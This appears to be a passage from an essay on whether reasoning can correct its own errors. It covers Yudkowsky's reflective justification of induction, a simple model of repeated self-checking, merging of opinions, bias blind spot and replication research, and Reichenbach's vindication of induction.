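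Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, defends Peirce by treating induction as severe testing. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the results and would very probably have fitted them less well had it been false. Suppose researchers give hormone treatment to a randomly chosen half of a group of women and, by chance, see more cancer among them. If they conclude that the treatment causes cancer, others who repeat the trial will rarely find such a large difference, which will expose the mistake. This seems right as an account of how people find errors, but it doesn't answer Laudan's objection, since the repeated trials rule out the treatment without revealing what does cause the cancer. Mayo mentions a weaker form of the thesis, in which scientists need only be able to tell whether a proposed replacement is closer to the truth than the refuted theory.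 That is easier to believe, but it means progress has to wait until someone thinks of the replacement.

### Yudkowsky's reflective loop

A person who draws beans from a sack learns about the rest only by reasoning from the beans she has seen to the ones she hasn't, and she may want to examine that step too. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how he would do so. He expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has. If asked why the future should resemble the past, he can cite Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two theories that explain the evidence equally well. He is tempted to justify the razor by saying that it has worked before, but that again assumes the future will resemble the past.

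He proposes treating "Should I trust Occam's razor?" and "Should I trust my brain?" as ordinary questions. He asks how well the razor has worked, whether probability theory supports it, and whether the universe looks like the kind of place where it would work. He also asks which sorts of problem his brain is good at. He finds some reason for doubt in its history, since it evolved for life on the savanna and not for mathematics, but also some reassurance, because natural selection would have eliminated brains that were hopeless at learning from experience. He does all this with the same brain and principles that he is examining. If one of the principles does badly, he changes it and re-examines everything with the improved set.

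Yudkowsky examines his methods of reasoning with those same methods, mainly because he can't see what else he could use. Whatever he did about the problem, he would be the one doing it, and if he handed the question to a computer program, trusting the program would be his own decision. He added that the brain seemed much more powerful than any program he might trust instead, though that comparison is now out of date. He also cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that people should always use all the information they have. Someone who set aside her best reasoning to examine it would examine it less well. And nobody could explain how to reason to a listener who had no rules of inference to begin with.

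Yudkowsky distinguishes this from simply accepting an unproved assumption. Someone who says she can't justify an assumption and will just accept it has stopped examining it, while he keeps examining the assumption he relies on. They may hold the same belief and differ only in how they respond to evidence against it. If the future stopped resembling the past even in the most basic ways, and he somehow survived, he would have to start questioning induction, but she has decided in advance not to. Bartley also wanted to hold everything open to criticism, but he gave up on justification, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that every belief needs a justification and that some justifications unavoidably form a loop.

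Yudkowsky's main example of improvement from within is the loss of religious faith. Believers notice, while they still believe and without first emptying their minds, that their prayers go unanswered, or that the God who consoles them can't tell them the hundredth digit of pi. Yudkowsky grants that if the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry and had been right about everything else, its account of its own origin would deserve to be taken seriously. As things are, any evidence against the Bible's reliability counts equally against its claim to be reliable.

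Yudkowsky does not accept every circular justification. He imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it, one saying that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The first sentence supports both itself and the second, but the mass of a helium atom could not have affected what somebody wrote there. Yudkowsky wants a believable account of how a mind came to be right. He thinks he can give one for a brain that evolved to learn from its surroundings, though he has to use that brain to give it.

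Yudkowsky leaves it to common sense to distinguish such loops from circular arguments, and admits that someone could call a scrap of paper reading "Trust me" a reflective loop. abramdemski, who agrees with the essay, remarks that most readers won't be able to tell bad circles from acceptable ones after reading it. Titelbaum's requirement would help here, because the sheet of paper would have read the same whatever helium weighed, while Occam's razor might have had a terrible record. But the counter-inductivist's argument meets that requirement too. Yudkowsky mentions minds like hers and advises against starting out with one, so his argument is for people who already reason tolerably well.

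### When checking makes things worse

Even those people can check too much. Suppose someone answers a large number of questions and then reviews her answers. Let *e* be the proportion of wrong answers before the review, *d* the probability that the review fixes a wrong answer, and *f* the probability that it spoils a right one. The proportion of wrong answers afterwards is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Say that 300 of her 1,000 answers are wrong, *d* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.05. The review fixes 180 of the 300 wrong answers and spoils 35 of the 700 right ones, which leaves 155 wrong. A second review leaves about 104. The gains keep shrinking, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil, and they stop when the two effects balance:

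d × e = f × (1 − e), so e = f / (d + f)

Suppose a reasoner who reviews her answers corrects 60 per cent of the wrong ones and spoils 5 per cent of the right ones. With repeated reviews, her error rate approaches 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or 7.7 per cent, whether it starts above or below that level. Each review closes 65 per cent of the remaining gap. A better reasoner who starts with only 50 wrong answers in 1,000, and reviews them with the same success, would fix 30 and spoil 47 or 48, so she would do better to leave her answers alone.

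| Reviews so far | Starts at 30% wrong | Starts at 5% wrong | Starts at 30% wrong, a third of it invisible to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 6.8% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 7.6% | 14.7% |
| Settles at | 7.7% | 7.7% | 14.7% |

In the last column, errors are no longer all equally easy to find. Suppose that 100 of the 300 wrong answers come from something like the bookkeeper's belief that 7 and 8 make 16, which this kind of review never catches. Suppose also that it catches 90 per cent of all other errors, including those it introduced by changing right answers. The first review again fixes 180 errors, so the reasoner has no sign yet that this case is different. But with further reviews, her error rate gets stuck at nearly 15 per cent. People who judge a way of checking by its early successes could easily miss this limit.

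The formula also gives a reason to worry about *f* more than people probably do. A reviewer who fixed every wrong answer on each pass but spoiled one right answer in twenty would settle at 4.8 per cent wrong. If she still missed 40 per cent of the wrong answers but spoiled only one right answer in a hundred, she would settle at 1.6 per cent.

Yudkowsky's reasoner reviews her principles as well as her answers, so her *d* and *f* will change. A good change helps with every later review. But she may throw out a sound principle by mistake, and if that lowers *d* to 0.3 and raises *f* to 0.15, her errors will settle at 33 per cent, above the 30 per cent she started with. She will also have to notice the mistake using only the principles she has left. She can keep every principle open to revision and still be slow to revise those that have worked well, and given this risk she probably should be.

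### The same draws, opposite predictions

Some errors are invisible because they lie in what a person believed before she looked at any evidence. In an example of Yudkowsky's, someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white, and wants the probability that the next will be red. It depends on how she thinks the maker filled the urn:

- **The maker picked a number at random between 0 and 1, and each ball has that chance of being red.** The answer is then (3 + 1) ÷ (9 + 2), or 4/11. This is Laplace's rule of succession, which amounts to Ida's method with two imaginary draws.
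- **The urn began with ten red balls and ten white, and the balls she draws stay out.** Seven red and four white are left, so the answer is 7/11.

Someone who believes the first story will take the white balls as a sign of more white to come, while someone who believes the second will take them as a sign of red. Both have updated correctly, so neither will find a mistake by checking her calculation. Yudkowsky adds that a person could even become less sure of the next sunrise every morning, if she were certain that each sunrise depended on drawing a "yes" from a barrel with a limited supply of them.

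It helps not to be certain how the urn was filled. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Priors as mathematical objects* observes that someone who is unsure can work it out from the draws. Suppose she starts by thinking the two stories equally likely. Three reds in nine draws had a 10 per cent chance under the first story and 15 per cent under the second, so she now favours the second by 3 to 2 and thinks the next ball has about a 53 per cent chance of being red. If she later draws an eleventh white ball, she can rule out the second story, while someone who was certain of that story could not make sense of the ball.

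David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Two people with different priors watch the same sequence of events and update on each one. Their opinions about its future will converge if they agree on which events are possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. For the exact condition, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states, let P and Q be the two priors. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if Q gives zero probability to every event to which P gives zero. In that case, with probability 1 according to Q:

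the largest gap, over all future events A, between P(A | first n observations) and Q(A | first n observations) shrinks to 0 as n grows.

If P ≪ Q as well, both people can be certain that they will end up agreeing.

Vera and Tom, for instance, know that a coin lands heads either 50 or 60 per cent of the time. Vera gives the 60 per cent hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and Tom gives it 0.9, so she expects heads with probability 0.51 and he expects it with probability 0.59. They then see 300 heads in 500 tosses. This favours the 60 per cent hypothesis by about 24,000 to 1, so both are now more than 99.9 per cent confident in it and make nearly the same predictions. Their friend Una was certain from the start that the coin was fair. She still is, and puts the 300 heads down to luck. Una would have agreed that any particular run of 500 tosses was possible, but she had ruled out heads making up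 60 per cent of the tosses in the long run, and the condition covers events like that too.

The theorem doesn't establish how long agreement will take, and it doesn't guarantee that people will agree on the truth. If the coin in fact landed heads 90 per cent of the time, Vera and Tom would both become certain that the figure was 60 per cent. The theorem also requires both of them to see the same evidence, and people who choose their own newspapers may not.

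But it does give some mathematical support to Yudkowsky's advice to exempt nothing from examination. An assumption that somebody refuses to examine works like Una's certainty, since no likelihood ratio, however large, can change a probability of 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended reserving such certainty for logical truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. Even a counter-inductivist could learn from a long run of sunrises if she started with a small probability that the sun rises regularly.

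### Endorsing a fallacy on reflection

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", proposed that something like Neurath's repairs justifies rules of inference. We give up a rule if it permits an inference that we can't accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule that we aren't willing to change. Goodman thought that once our rules and inferences agree, both are justified. He admitted that this was circular but considered the circle virtuous. John Rawls later called this state of agreement reflective equilibrium.

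Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett, a philosopher and a psychologist, objected in 1980 that people can reach this state with bad rules. Many gamblers believe that after a long run of red at roulette, black is due. Some of them would probably accept this rule on reflection, because it agrees with all the bets they find sensible. Stich and Nisbett found the rule in a nineteenth-century logic textbook, whose author taught that the longer a face of a die fails to appear, the more certain it is to come up. It is hard to believe that the rule was justified for that author, as Goodman's test implies.

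The gambler's rule would be a good one for drawing balls, without putting them back, from an urn that began with ten red and ten white. His mistake is to apply it to a roulette wheel, where a number stays on the wheel after it has come up. This is one of the errors in the last column of the table, and he will never discover it if he consults only his own sense of which bets are reasonable.

Goodman's defenders can reply that the gambler hasn't considered enough. Rawls and Norman Daniels, writing about ethics, wanted people to weigh background theories and rival views as well as their own rules and judgements. A gambler who did the same would have to take account of probability theory, and he could count how often black follows five reds and find that it comes up about as often as usual. I suspect this would correct most gamblers, but perhaps not one who answers that the balance will be restored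 later in the evening. Defenders who reply this way also concede something to Stich and Nisbett, because the count is useful for showing how the wheel behaves, and the wheel would behave that way even if the gambler's rules and bets had never conflicted.

Stich and Nisbett suggested instead that to call a rule justified is to claim that it fits the considered practice of the people the speaker regards as authorities. Most of us would choose statisticians, and would then have to say that the gambler's rule is unjustified. But the gambler may choose the author of the logic textbook as his authority, and then he can call his rule justified.

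## Evidence on whether people, groups and sciences correct their errors

The gambler could keep his rule because he relied only on his own sense of which bets were reasonable. Psychologists have measured how well people find their own errors and what changes when someone else looks for them.

### The bias blind spot

Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, such as taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances. The students rated how much they and the average American showed each one, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). They gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Stanford students may really be less biased than most Americans, so the researchers then asked 30 students in the following year's course to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80,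 but the students in a class can't on average be less biased than the class average.

Another 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this. When the researchers asked what the most accurate measures available would show, only 19 of the 79 thought they had rated themselves too highly. The other 60 weren't all wrong, but if the 91 were typical of Stanford, only about 45 of them could be better than the middle student. That means at least 34 of the 79 had overrated themselves, and at least 15 of those didn't suspect it.

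In the last experiment, 20 pairs of strangers took a bogus test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one member of each pair, chosen at random, that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. In 15 pairs, the one with the good score rated the test more highly than her partner did. People in those pairs said the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a 7-point scale) more than their own (3.57). Most of this difference came from people with good scores, who thought their partners were making excuses.

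These samples were small, but the main result has held up. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the classmate survey and the better-than-average test with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. They preregistered their plans, publishing them before collecting data. They found the blind spot in every sample, and in the largest, only 109 of 621 people admitted to flattering themselves.

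They also found a mistake in Pronin and her colleagues' conclusion that people don't claim to be less prone than others to failings that are easy to notice, such as procrastination or fear of public speaking. In the larger samples people did claim this, though less strongly than for biases. The original survey was probably too small to detect it.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found a somewhat smaller gap in two further experiments with 1,057 people:

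| Participants and year of publication | Scale | Rating of self | Rating of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Stanford students, 2002 | 1 to 9 | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| 30 Stanford students, 2002 | 1 to 9 | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| 45 Hong Kong students, 2021 | 1 to 9 | 5.60 | 6.35 |
| 303 American adults, 2021 | 1 to 9 | 4.64 | 5.78 |
| 621 American adults, 2021 | 1 to 9 | 4.69 | 6.48 |
| 653 North American adults, 2022 | 1 to 7 | 4.20 | 4.73 |
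| 404 North American adults, 2022 | 1 to 7 | 4.36 | 4.84 |

Psychologists disagree about why people see less bias in themselves than in others. Pronin argues that people look for signs of bias in their own thoughts and find none, because most biases work unnoticed. If they would find nothing whether or not they were biased, finding nothing is no evidence that they are unbiased. But Mandel and colleagues' participants said that, even when rating themselves, they relied more on how people generally behave than on looking inward.

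Mandel's team suspects that the wording of the task contributes to the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others. Participants read that people show a certain tendency, so they reasonably give the average person a high rating, but the description doesn't mention them in particular. In the first of the two experiments, 74 per cent of participants rated the average person above the middle of the scale, while only 50 per cent rated themselves above it. The wording may explain part of this gap, but it doesn't excuse all of it, because a statement about people in general is also evidence about the person reading it.

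Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that students who did better on measures of ability and reflective thinking had larger bias blind spots. A New Yorker article took this to mean that clever people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on LessWrong, points out that West and his colleagues had said most biases are less common among people of higher ability.

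Mandel's results fit this reading. In both experiments, scores on an ability test had a weak correlation of 0.20 with the size of the blind spot. In the second, people with higher scores were less prone to three of the six biases tested, including judging a decision by its outcome. But with one exception, the people who claimed the most immunity to a bias were no less prone to it than anyone else. A person's belief that she is unusually objective is therefore very weak evidence that she is.

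### Rejecting one's own arguments

If people see bias in others so readily, they might also find mistakes in their own reasoning when they think it is someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They asked 237 people online to solve five short logic problems and explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their answer and another participant's argument for a different one, and could change their answers. For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's real answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's own.

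About half the participants (53 per cent) said afterwards that they had noticed. Of those who hadn't, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often than their arguments for right ones (66 against 41 per cent). A second experiment with 174 people gave similar figures, 69 and 43 per cent. No other team seems to have run a direct replication.

The second experiment also tested ordinary self-checking. Participants gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could revise it. On the problem that the researchers later switched, 13 per cent of those who had been right changed their answers, as did 17 per cent of those who had been wrong, some to another wrong answer. The proportion of right answers fell from 63 to 57 per cent. If people kept reviewing their answers at these rates, they would do better to keep their first answers.

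When the people who missed the switch evaluated the "stranger's" argument, the proportion of right answers among them rose from 43 per cent to 64. This exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers had told everyone who was wrong that they had chosen the right answer. A participant could correct her mistake just by keeping the answer shown as hers. Participants rejected 58 per cent of the arguments overall, and if they had rejected that share at random, 51 per cent would have ended up right. The remaining 13 points of the increase came from their ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

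Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a news report on the experiments, adds that the people who spotted the trick tended to be better reasoners, so the rest may not have been paying much attention. Inattention could explain why they missed the switch, but it less easily explains why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

A harder problem is that the switch made the participant think both that the argument came from someone else and that it opposed her own answer. Trouche and colleagues think the disagreement is what matters, because earlier experiments had found that people examine an argument more carefully when they reject its conclusion. If they are right, a friend who already agrees with you is a poor critic, and you might get some of the benefit alone by arguing against yourself.

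### Training and its limits

People can learn to argue against themselves. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) gave people one training session, either a roughly 30-minute video or a computer game that took about an hour. Both explained three biases and taught ways to counter them, such as considering alternative explanations. The game also made players commit the biases, showed them how biased their choices had been and gave them practice problems.

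Across two experiments and six biases, the games reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and at least 24 per cent two or three months later. The videos reduced bias by at least 19 per cent at both times. The games' larger effect suggests that personal feedback helps, but the games also took twice as long and taught more rules of logic and statistics.

People may do well on a test of bias because they know what it is testing. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) looked for an effect of training when students weren't expecting a test. Business students in Paris played one of the games at some point within a few weeks. In a regular class, they also worked on a case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, in which they had to decide whether a racing team should race despite a risk of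 engine failure. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, but suggested no pattern by itself. Students had to compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, to see that an engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

Of the 108 students who hadn't yet had the training, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 who had. The students had picked their own training dates, so the keener ones might have gone first, and the trained group did score a little higher on a test of reflective thinking. The researchers still found an effect after adjusting for this. The difference was bigger among the 50 students who trained within a day before or after the case, who should have been more alike. In that group, 50 per cent of those already trained chose to race, compared with 86 per cent of those not yet trained.

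This is good evidence that training can transfer to a new setting, but most trained students still made the wrong choice. The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker. Among the 57 students who had trained at least six weeks earlier, 63.2 per cent chose to race, 9 points below the untrained group. A gap that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small. The result also comes from a single field experiment, as PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes.

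The trained students also had smaller blind spots and were less confident in their decisions, whichever way they decided. Their lower confidence makes sense because they were wrong more than half the time.

### Groups and the selection task

One of the exercises in the game was a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, called the selection task. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show A, D, 4 and 7. The player has to say which cards she must turn over to test this rule:

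*If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.*

Most people choose the A, or the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 can't test the rule, which allows any letter behind it. People who choose the 4 are looking for a case that fits the rule, and they neglect the 7, which could refute it.

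David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of the task to 143 American undergraduates in 1998. Only 9 per cent of the 32 who worked alone got it right, compared with 75 per cent of the 20 groups of five or six. Voting would not have produced this result, since most members would have voted for the wrong cards. If 9 per cent of people can solve the task alone, a group of that size has only about a 40 per cent chance of including one of them, so some groups probably worked out an answer that no member had started with. The 9 per cent figure rests on only three successes, but other studies of the abstract task have usually found figures near 10 per cent.

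Later experiments support the result. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier found in 2014 that arguments explain why groups reason well better than the confidence of their members does. Mercier and other colleagues reported in 2016 that discussion also helped Japanese participants, even though one might have expected them to avoid open disagreement.

These puzzles have answers that one person can demonstrate to another in a minute or two. A student can more or less settle the matter by pointing out that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Members of a committee debating whether to close a school can't demonstrate the right answer to one another this way. If everyone in a group starts from the same mistake, they have little reason to examine the arguments for it and may just give one another more of them.

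### Mercier and Sperber's explanation

*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) offers an evolutionary explanation of these results. It proposes that the function of reasoning, in the sense of explicit deliberation rather than inference in general, is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others produce. Someone who wants to persuade should look for arguments on her own side. She doesn't need to perfect them in advance, because she can learn from her listener's objections which ones need work. The listener should be more careful, since he stands to lose if he accepts a bad argument. If so, people should reason badly alone and better in debate. Mercier has since argued that the more people's opinions conflict, the more they evaluate arguments instead of producing them, and the better the results.

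The theory also requires listeners to respond to the argument and not just to the speaker. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's standing affects how much effort people put into understanding her reasons, but not how they judge those reasons once they have made the effort. They report an experiment in which people evaluated equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and the source didn't seem to affect their evaluations. This is encouraging, but outside a laboratory people can ignore a critic they distrust, even if her argument might have convinced them had they read it.

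Critics have mostly attacked the claim about function. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, accept that reasoning has the form of a dialogue and probably began as one, but think its function is to help people deliberate. Another commentary published with theirs suggests that biased reasoning may have several uses in an individual's thinking, which together make up for its disadvantages.

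Groups did better on the selection task whatever reasoning evolved for. The disagreement matters more for what to expect of people working alone. If reasoning is for deliberation and borrows the form of a debate, a person should be able to learn to take both sides in her own head. The training experiments give this some support, but few of Trouche's participants took the other side without help, even though they had their own arguments in front of them and a chance to reconsider.

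### Replication in science

Scientists have these habits too. *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning* (Mercier and Heintz, 2013) applies the theory to them. If scientists mostly look for support for what they already believe and check it lightly, then a science will depend on scientists to find one another's mistakes.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of some 270 researchers, published the results of an attempt to repeat 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported a statistically significant effect (roughly, one that chance alone would rarely produce). Only 36 per cent of the replications found one, and their effects were on average about half the original size.

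Larger and more recent projects have had similar results. A network of Brazilian laboratories repeated 47 biomedical experiments and reported in 2025 that fewer than half had replicated by any of its five criteria. In 2026 a project called SCORE reported on claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. About half of the papers replicated, and the typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

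The Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012) that a field can become less credible over time as well as more so. His argument gives a reason not to treat the figures above as proof that science corrects itself just because scientists discovered them. Errors come to light only if somebody checks, and journals and universities reward new discoveries far more than checks on old ones. A survey of psychology journals, also published in 2012, estimated that only about 1 per cent of articles were replications, and these succeeded more often when the original authors had taken part.

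Research on the bias blind spot is an example of slow correction. By March 2021, Google Scholar listed 1,129 citations of the 2002 article, but Chandrashekar and colleagues knew of no direct replication published before their own. The article's conclusion about procrastination had therefore gone uncorrected for 19 years, although a survey of a few hundred people was enough to show that it was wrong.

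A failed replication doesn't by itself show that the original claim was false. Sleegers et al. (2024) make this point in *When replication fails*, after failing to reproduce a well-known finding about cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes and actions conflict. They tested one procedure for producing dissonance, and they accept that no single study could refute the theory, because critics can always question some detail of the design. That is fair, but it also lets defenders of any theory dismiss every failed test. Sleegers et al. made this harder by having experts review the design before anyone knew which side the results would favour.

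### After a failed replication

A failed replication should still lower people's confidence in an effect. Suppose a psychologist thinks it 50 per cent likely that an effect is real. A replication has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real and a 2.5 per cent chance of reporting it if it is not. If the replication finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.975, and her confidence should drop to about 9 per cent. It should drop less if she thinks a real effect would be smaller than first reported, since the replication could then easily have missed it.

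In a 2021 study, Alexander McDiarmid and colleagues compared psychologists' beliefs before and after the results of four large replication projects. The psychologists changed their minds in the right direction and by about as much as they had said they would, but by less than they should have according to a Bayesian calculation. The researchers found no sign that the psychologists became more critical of a replication when it threatened something they already believed. The psychologists did better than studies of the bias blind spot would suggest, perhaps because they had committed in advance to how they would respond.

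The literature as a whole changes more slowly. In a 2022 analysis of 98 articles that the Open Science Collaboration had tried to replicate, Paul von Hippel found that a failed replication reduced an article's citations by only 5 to 9 per cent compared with a successful one, a difference that might be due to chance. Fewer than 3 per cent of the papers that cited an original study also cited the attempt to replicate it, so someone who learned about an effect from the citing papers would usually have had no hint that anyone had failed to find it.

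All of this evidence comes from people reasoning, and much of it from the same statistical tests that had supported the findings that failed to replicate. But the replicators used more participants and chose their analyses before they saw the data, and their reputations mostly didn't depend on the original result. They used familiar methods in a way that didn't repeat the same mistake, like the bookkeeper who adds from the bottom of the column.

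Changing what scientists gain from a result also seems to help. Some journals now offer registered reports, in which they review a study's plan and agree to publish the study whatever the results. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 of these with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles and 44 per cent of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the difference. But psychologists are unlikely to be right about 96 per cent of their hypotheses, so many of the wrong ones probably never reached a journal.

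## The argument that if anything works, reasoning works

Replications and registered reports help people use statistics better, but they don't help someone who doubts every inference from past cases to future ones. Hume argued that nobody can show such inferences, called induction, to be reliable without relying on them. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach agreed, but in 1938 he proposed that people still have good reason to use induction, because if any way of predicting the future works, induction works too.

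### Validation and vindication

Herbert Feigl, who helped found the Vienna Circle, called this kind of reason a vindication and contrasted it with validation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Feigl* explains. Validating a rule means deriving it from a higher one. A traffic warden can validate a parking ticket by pointing to a by-law, and the by-law by pointing to an act of parliament. Validation ends at the principles that govern the whole system. People can only vindicate their decision to adopt those principles, by showing that it serves a goal, such as crossing town safely.

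The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that no sensible question remained at that point. According to Henderson, he said that we can ask whether an act is legal, but not whether the law of the land as a whole is legal. He thought it equally confused to ask whether induction is reasonable, since relying on induction is part of what "reasonable" means. Feigl (1961) answers in *On the Vindication of Induction* that "reasonable" is ambiguous. Even if induction is reasonable by definition, we can still ask whether adopting it is a good way to get successful predictions.

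Feigl also recognized that this vindication of induction, unlike the justification of nearly every other plan, can't use inductive evidence. A prospector needs some inductive evidence that there is gold in the area, or his search is just wishful thinking. Reichenbach had to show that a method serves a goal without having any evidence that it will succeed, so Feigl called this vindication a "limiting or degenerate case" of justification.

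### Reichenbach's wager

Reichenbach compared us to a blind man lost in the mountains who finds a trail with his stick. The man doesn't know where the trail goes, and it may take him over a cliff. He follows it because, if he can get out at all, it will be by feeling his way along the trail.

Reichenbach made the argument exact by taking the aim of induction to be finding the limits of frequencies. Briesen's *In Defence of Science* explains this with poisonous mushrooms. Suppose that 800 of the first 1,000 people to eat death caps died, a frequency of 0.8. This frequency will change as more people eat them. It has a limit *p* if, for any margin, however small, it eventually comes within that margin of *p* and stays there. Reichenbach counted the world as uniform if such limits exist. His inductive rule, now known as the straight rule, is to estimate the limit as the frequency observed so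 far.

Anyone who follows the straight rule is certain to find the limit if there is one. If the limit is 0.8, the observed frequency will at some point come within 0.01 of 0.8 and stay there, and so will her estimates, because they are the same numbers. If there is no limit, nobody can find it. Reichenbach's options were therefore:

| | Nature is uniform | Nature is not uniform |
|---|---|---|
| **Use induction** | Succeeds in the long run | Fails |
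| **Use another method** | May succeed or fail | Fails |

Induction does at least as well as the alternative whether or not nature is uniform, so a person can choose it without knowing whether nature is uniform. Reichenbach called the estimate she reaches by induction a "posit", which she acts on as if it were true, much as a gambler backs a horse. He didn't think the argument gave her a reason to believe the estimate.

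### The clairvoyant and the missing option

The bottom right entry in the table is wrong, which Briesen considers the most damaging objection to the argument. Even if the frequency of deaths had no limit, a clairvoyant could foresee whether the next person to eat a death cap would die. Prediction may not even require clairvoyance. Suppose a light flashes red once, green twice, red four times, green eight times, and so on. The proportion of red flashes keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so it has no limit, and the straight rule never settles on an estimate. But anyone who spotted the pattern could predict every flash.

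Reichenbach replied that a reliable clairvoyant would herself be a kind of uniformity. Her rate of correct predictions would have a limit, and people could find it by applying induction to her record. That is true, but it gives them a reason to use induction only when deciding whether to trust her. They would still have no reason to use it on the mushrooms if she could do better. Gerhard Schurz has since tried to close this gap.

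The table also leaves out the option of making no prediction. People want to avoid false beliefs as well as hold true ones, or else they should believe everything. In a world without uniformity, they would best avoid false beliefs by suspending judgement. Reichenbach advised a man who wants to fish in unknown waters to cast his net, since otherwise he is certain to catch nothing. Marc Lange objected that this assumes casting is free. If a catch is worth $100 and a cast costs $10 in fuel, the man should cast only if he thinks his chance of a catch is above 10 per cent. But Reichenbach's argument was supposed to work without any estimate of the chance of success.

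Briesen answers that people have to make predictions to survive, so suspending judgement often isn't a real option. This seems right about which mushrooms to eat, but less so about how stars form, since people could live well without an opinion on that. Briesen accepts that this answer goes beyond the goal of truth and relies on practical needs.

### Other rules with the same guarantee

Reichenbach knew that other rules are also certain to find the limit if there is one. Any rule will do if its estimates get closer and closer to those of the straight rule. Ida's methods, which add imaginary draws to the real ones, all have this property, however many imaginary draws they add. So does a rule that starts by turning the evidence upside down. Suppose that four fifths of the people who eat death caps go on dying:

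| Rule for estimating the death rate | After 1,000 cases | After 100,000 | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the observed rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Add a million imaginary cases, half of them fatal | 50% | 53% | 77% |
| Swap deaths and survivals for the first million cases, then use the observed rate | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Someone who follows the last rule in the table reasons counter-inductively at first and switches to induction later. She will find the limit eventually, but it would be unwise to rely on her predictions before then. Reichenbach's guarantee concerns only the long run, so it doesn't restrict what people should expect after 1,000 cases or any other particular number. Briesen replies that we never know whether we have reached the limit because science is open-ended. That is a fair defence of the straight rule, but it defends the last rule equally well.

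Reichenbach preferred the straight rule because it is simpler and, he thought, less risky. His former student Wesley Salmon tried to rule out its rivals by showing that they lead to contradictions. Salmon, in *On Vindicating Induction*, imposes two conditions:

- **Normalisation.** The estimates for all the possible outcomes must add up to 100 per cent. A rule that reverses the evidence has trouble with this when there are more than two outcomes. If 80 per cent of people died, 15 per cent fell ill and 5 per cent were unharmed, subtracting each figure from 100 would give 20, 85 and 95 per cent, which add up to 200.
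- **Linguistic invariance.** The estimates must not depend on the words people use to describe the evidence. With two imaginary draws, one red and one white, Ida put the chance of red at 67 per cent. If she had called some white balls "cream" and the rest "ivory", she would have divided the imaginary draws among three colours and arrived at 64 per cent.

The straight rule has a similar problem with Goodman's "grue", however, because it predicts that later emeralds will be both green and grue, which would make them blue. To avoid this contradiction, Salmon had to restrict the words the rule can use, which brings back Goodman's question of which patterns are worth projecting. In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Salmon acknowledged that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most other philosophers.

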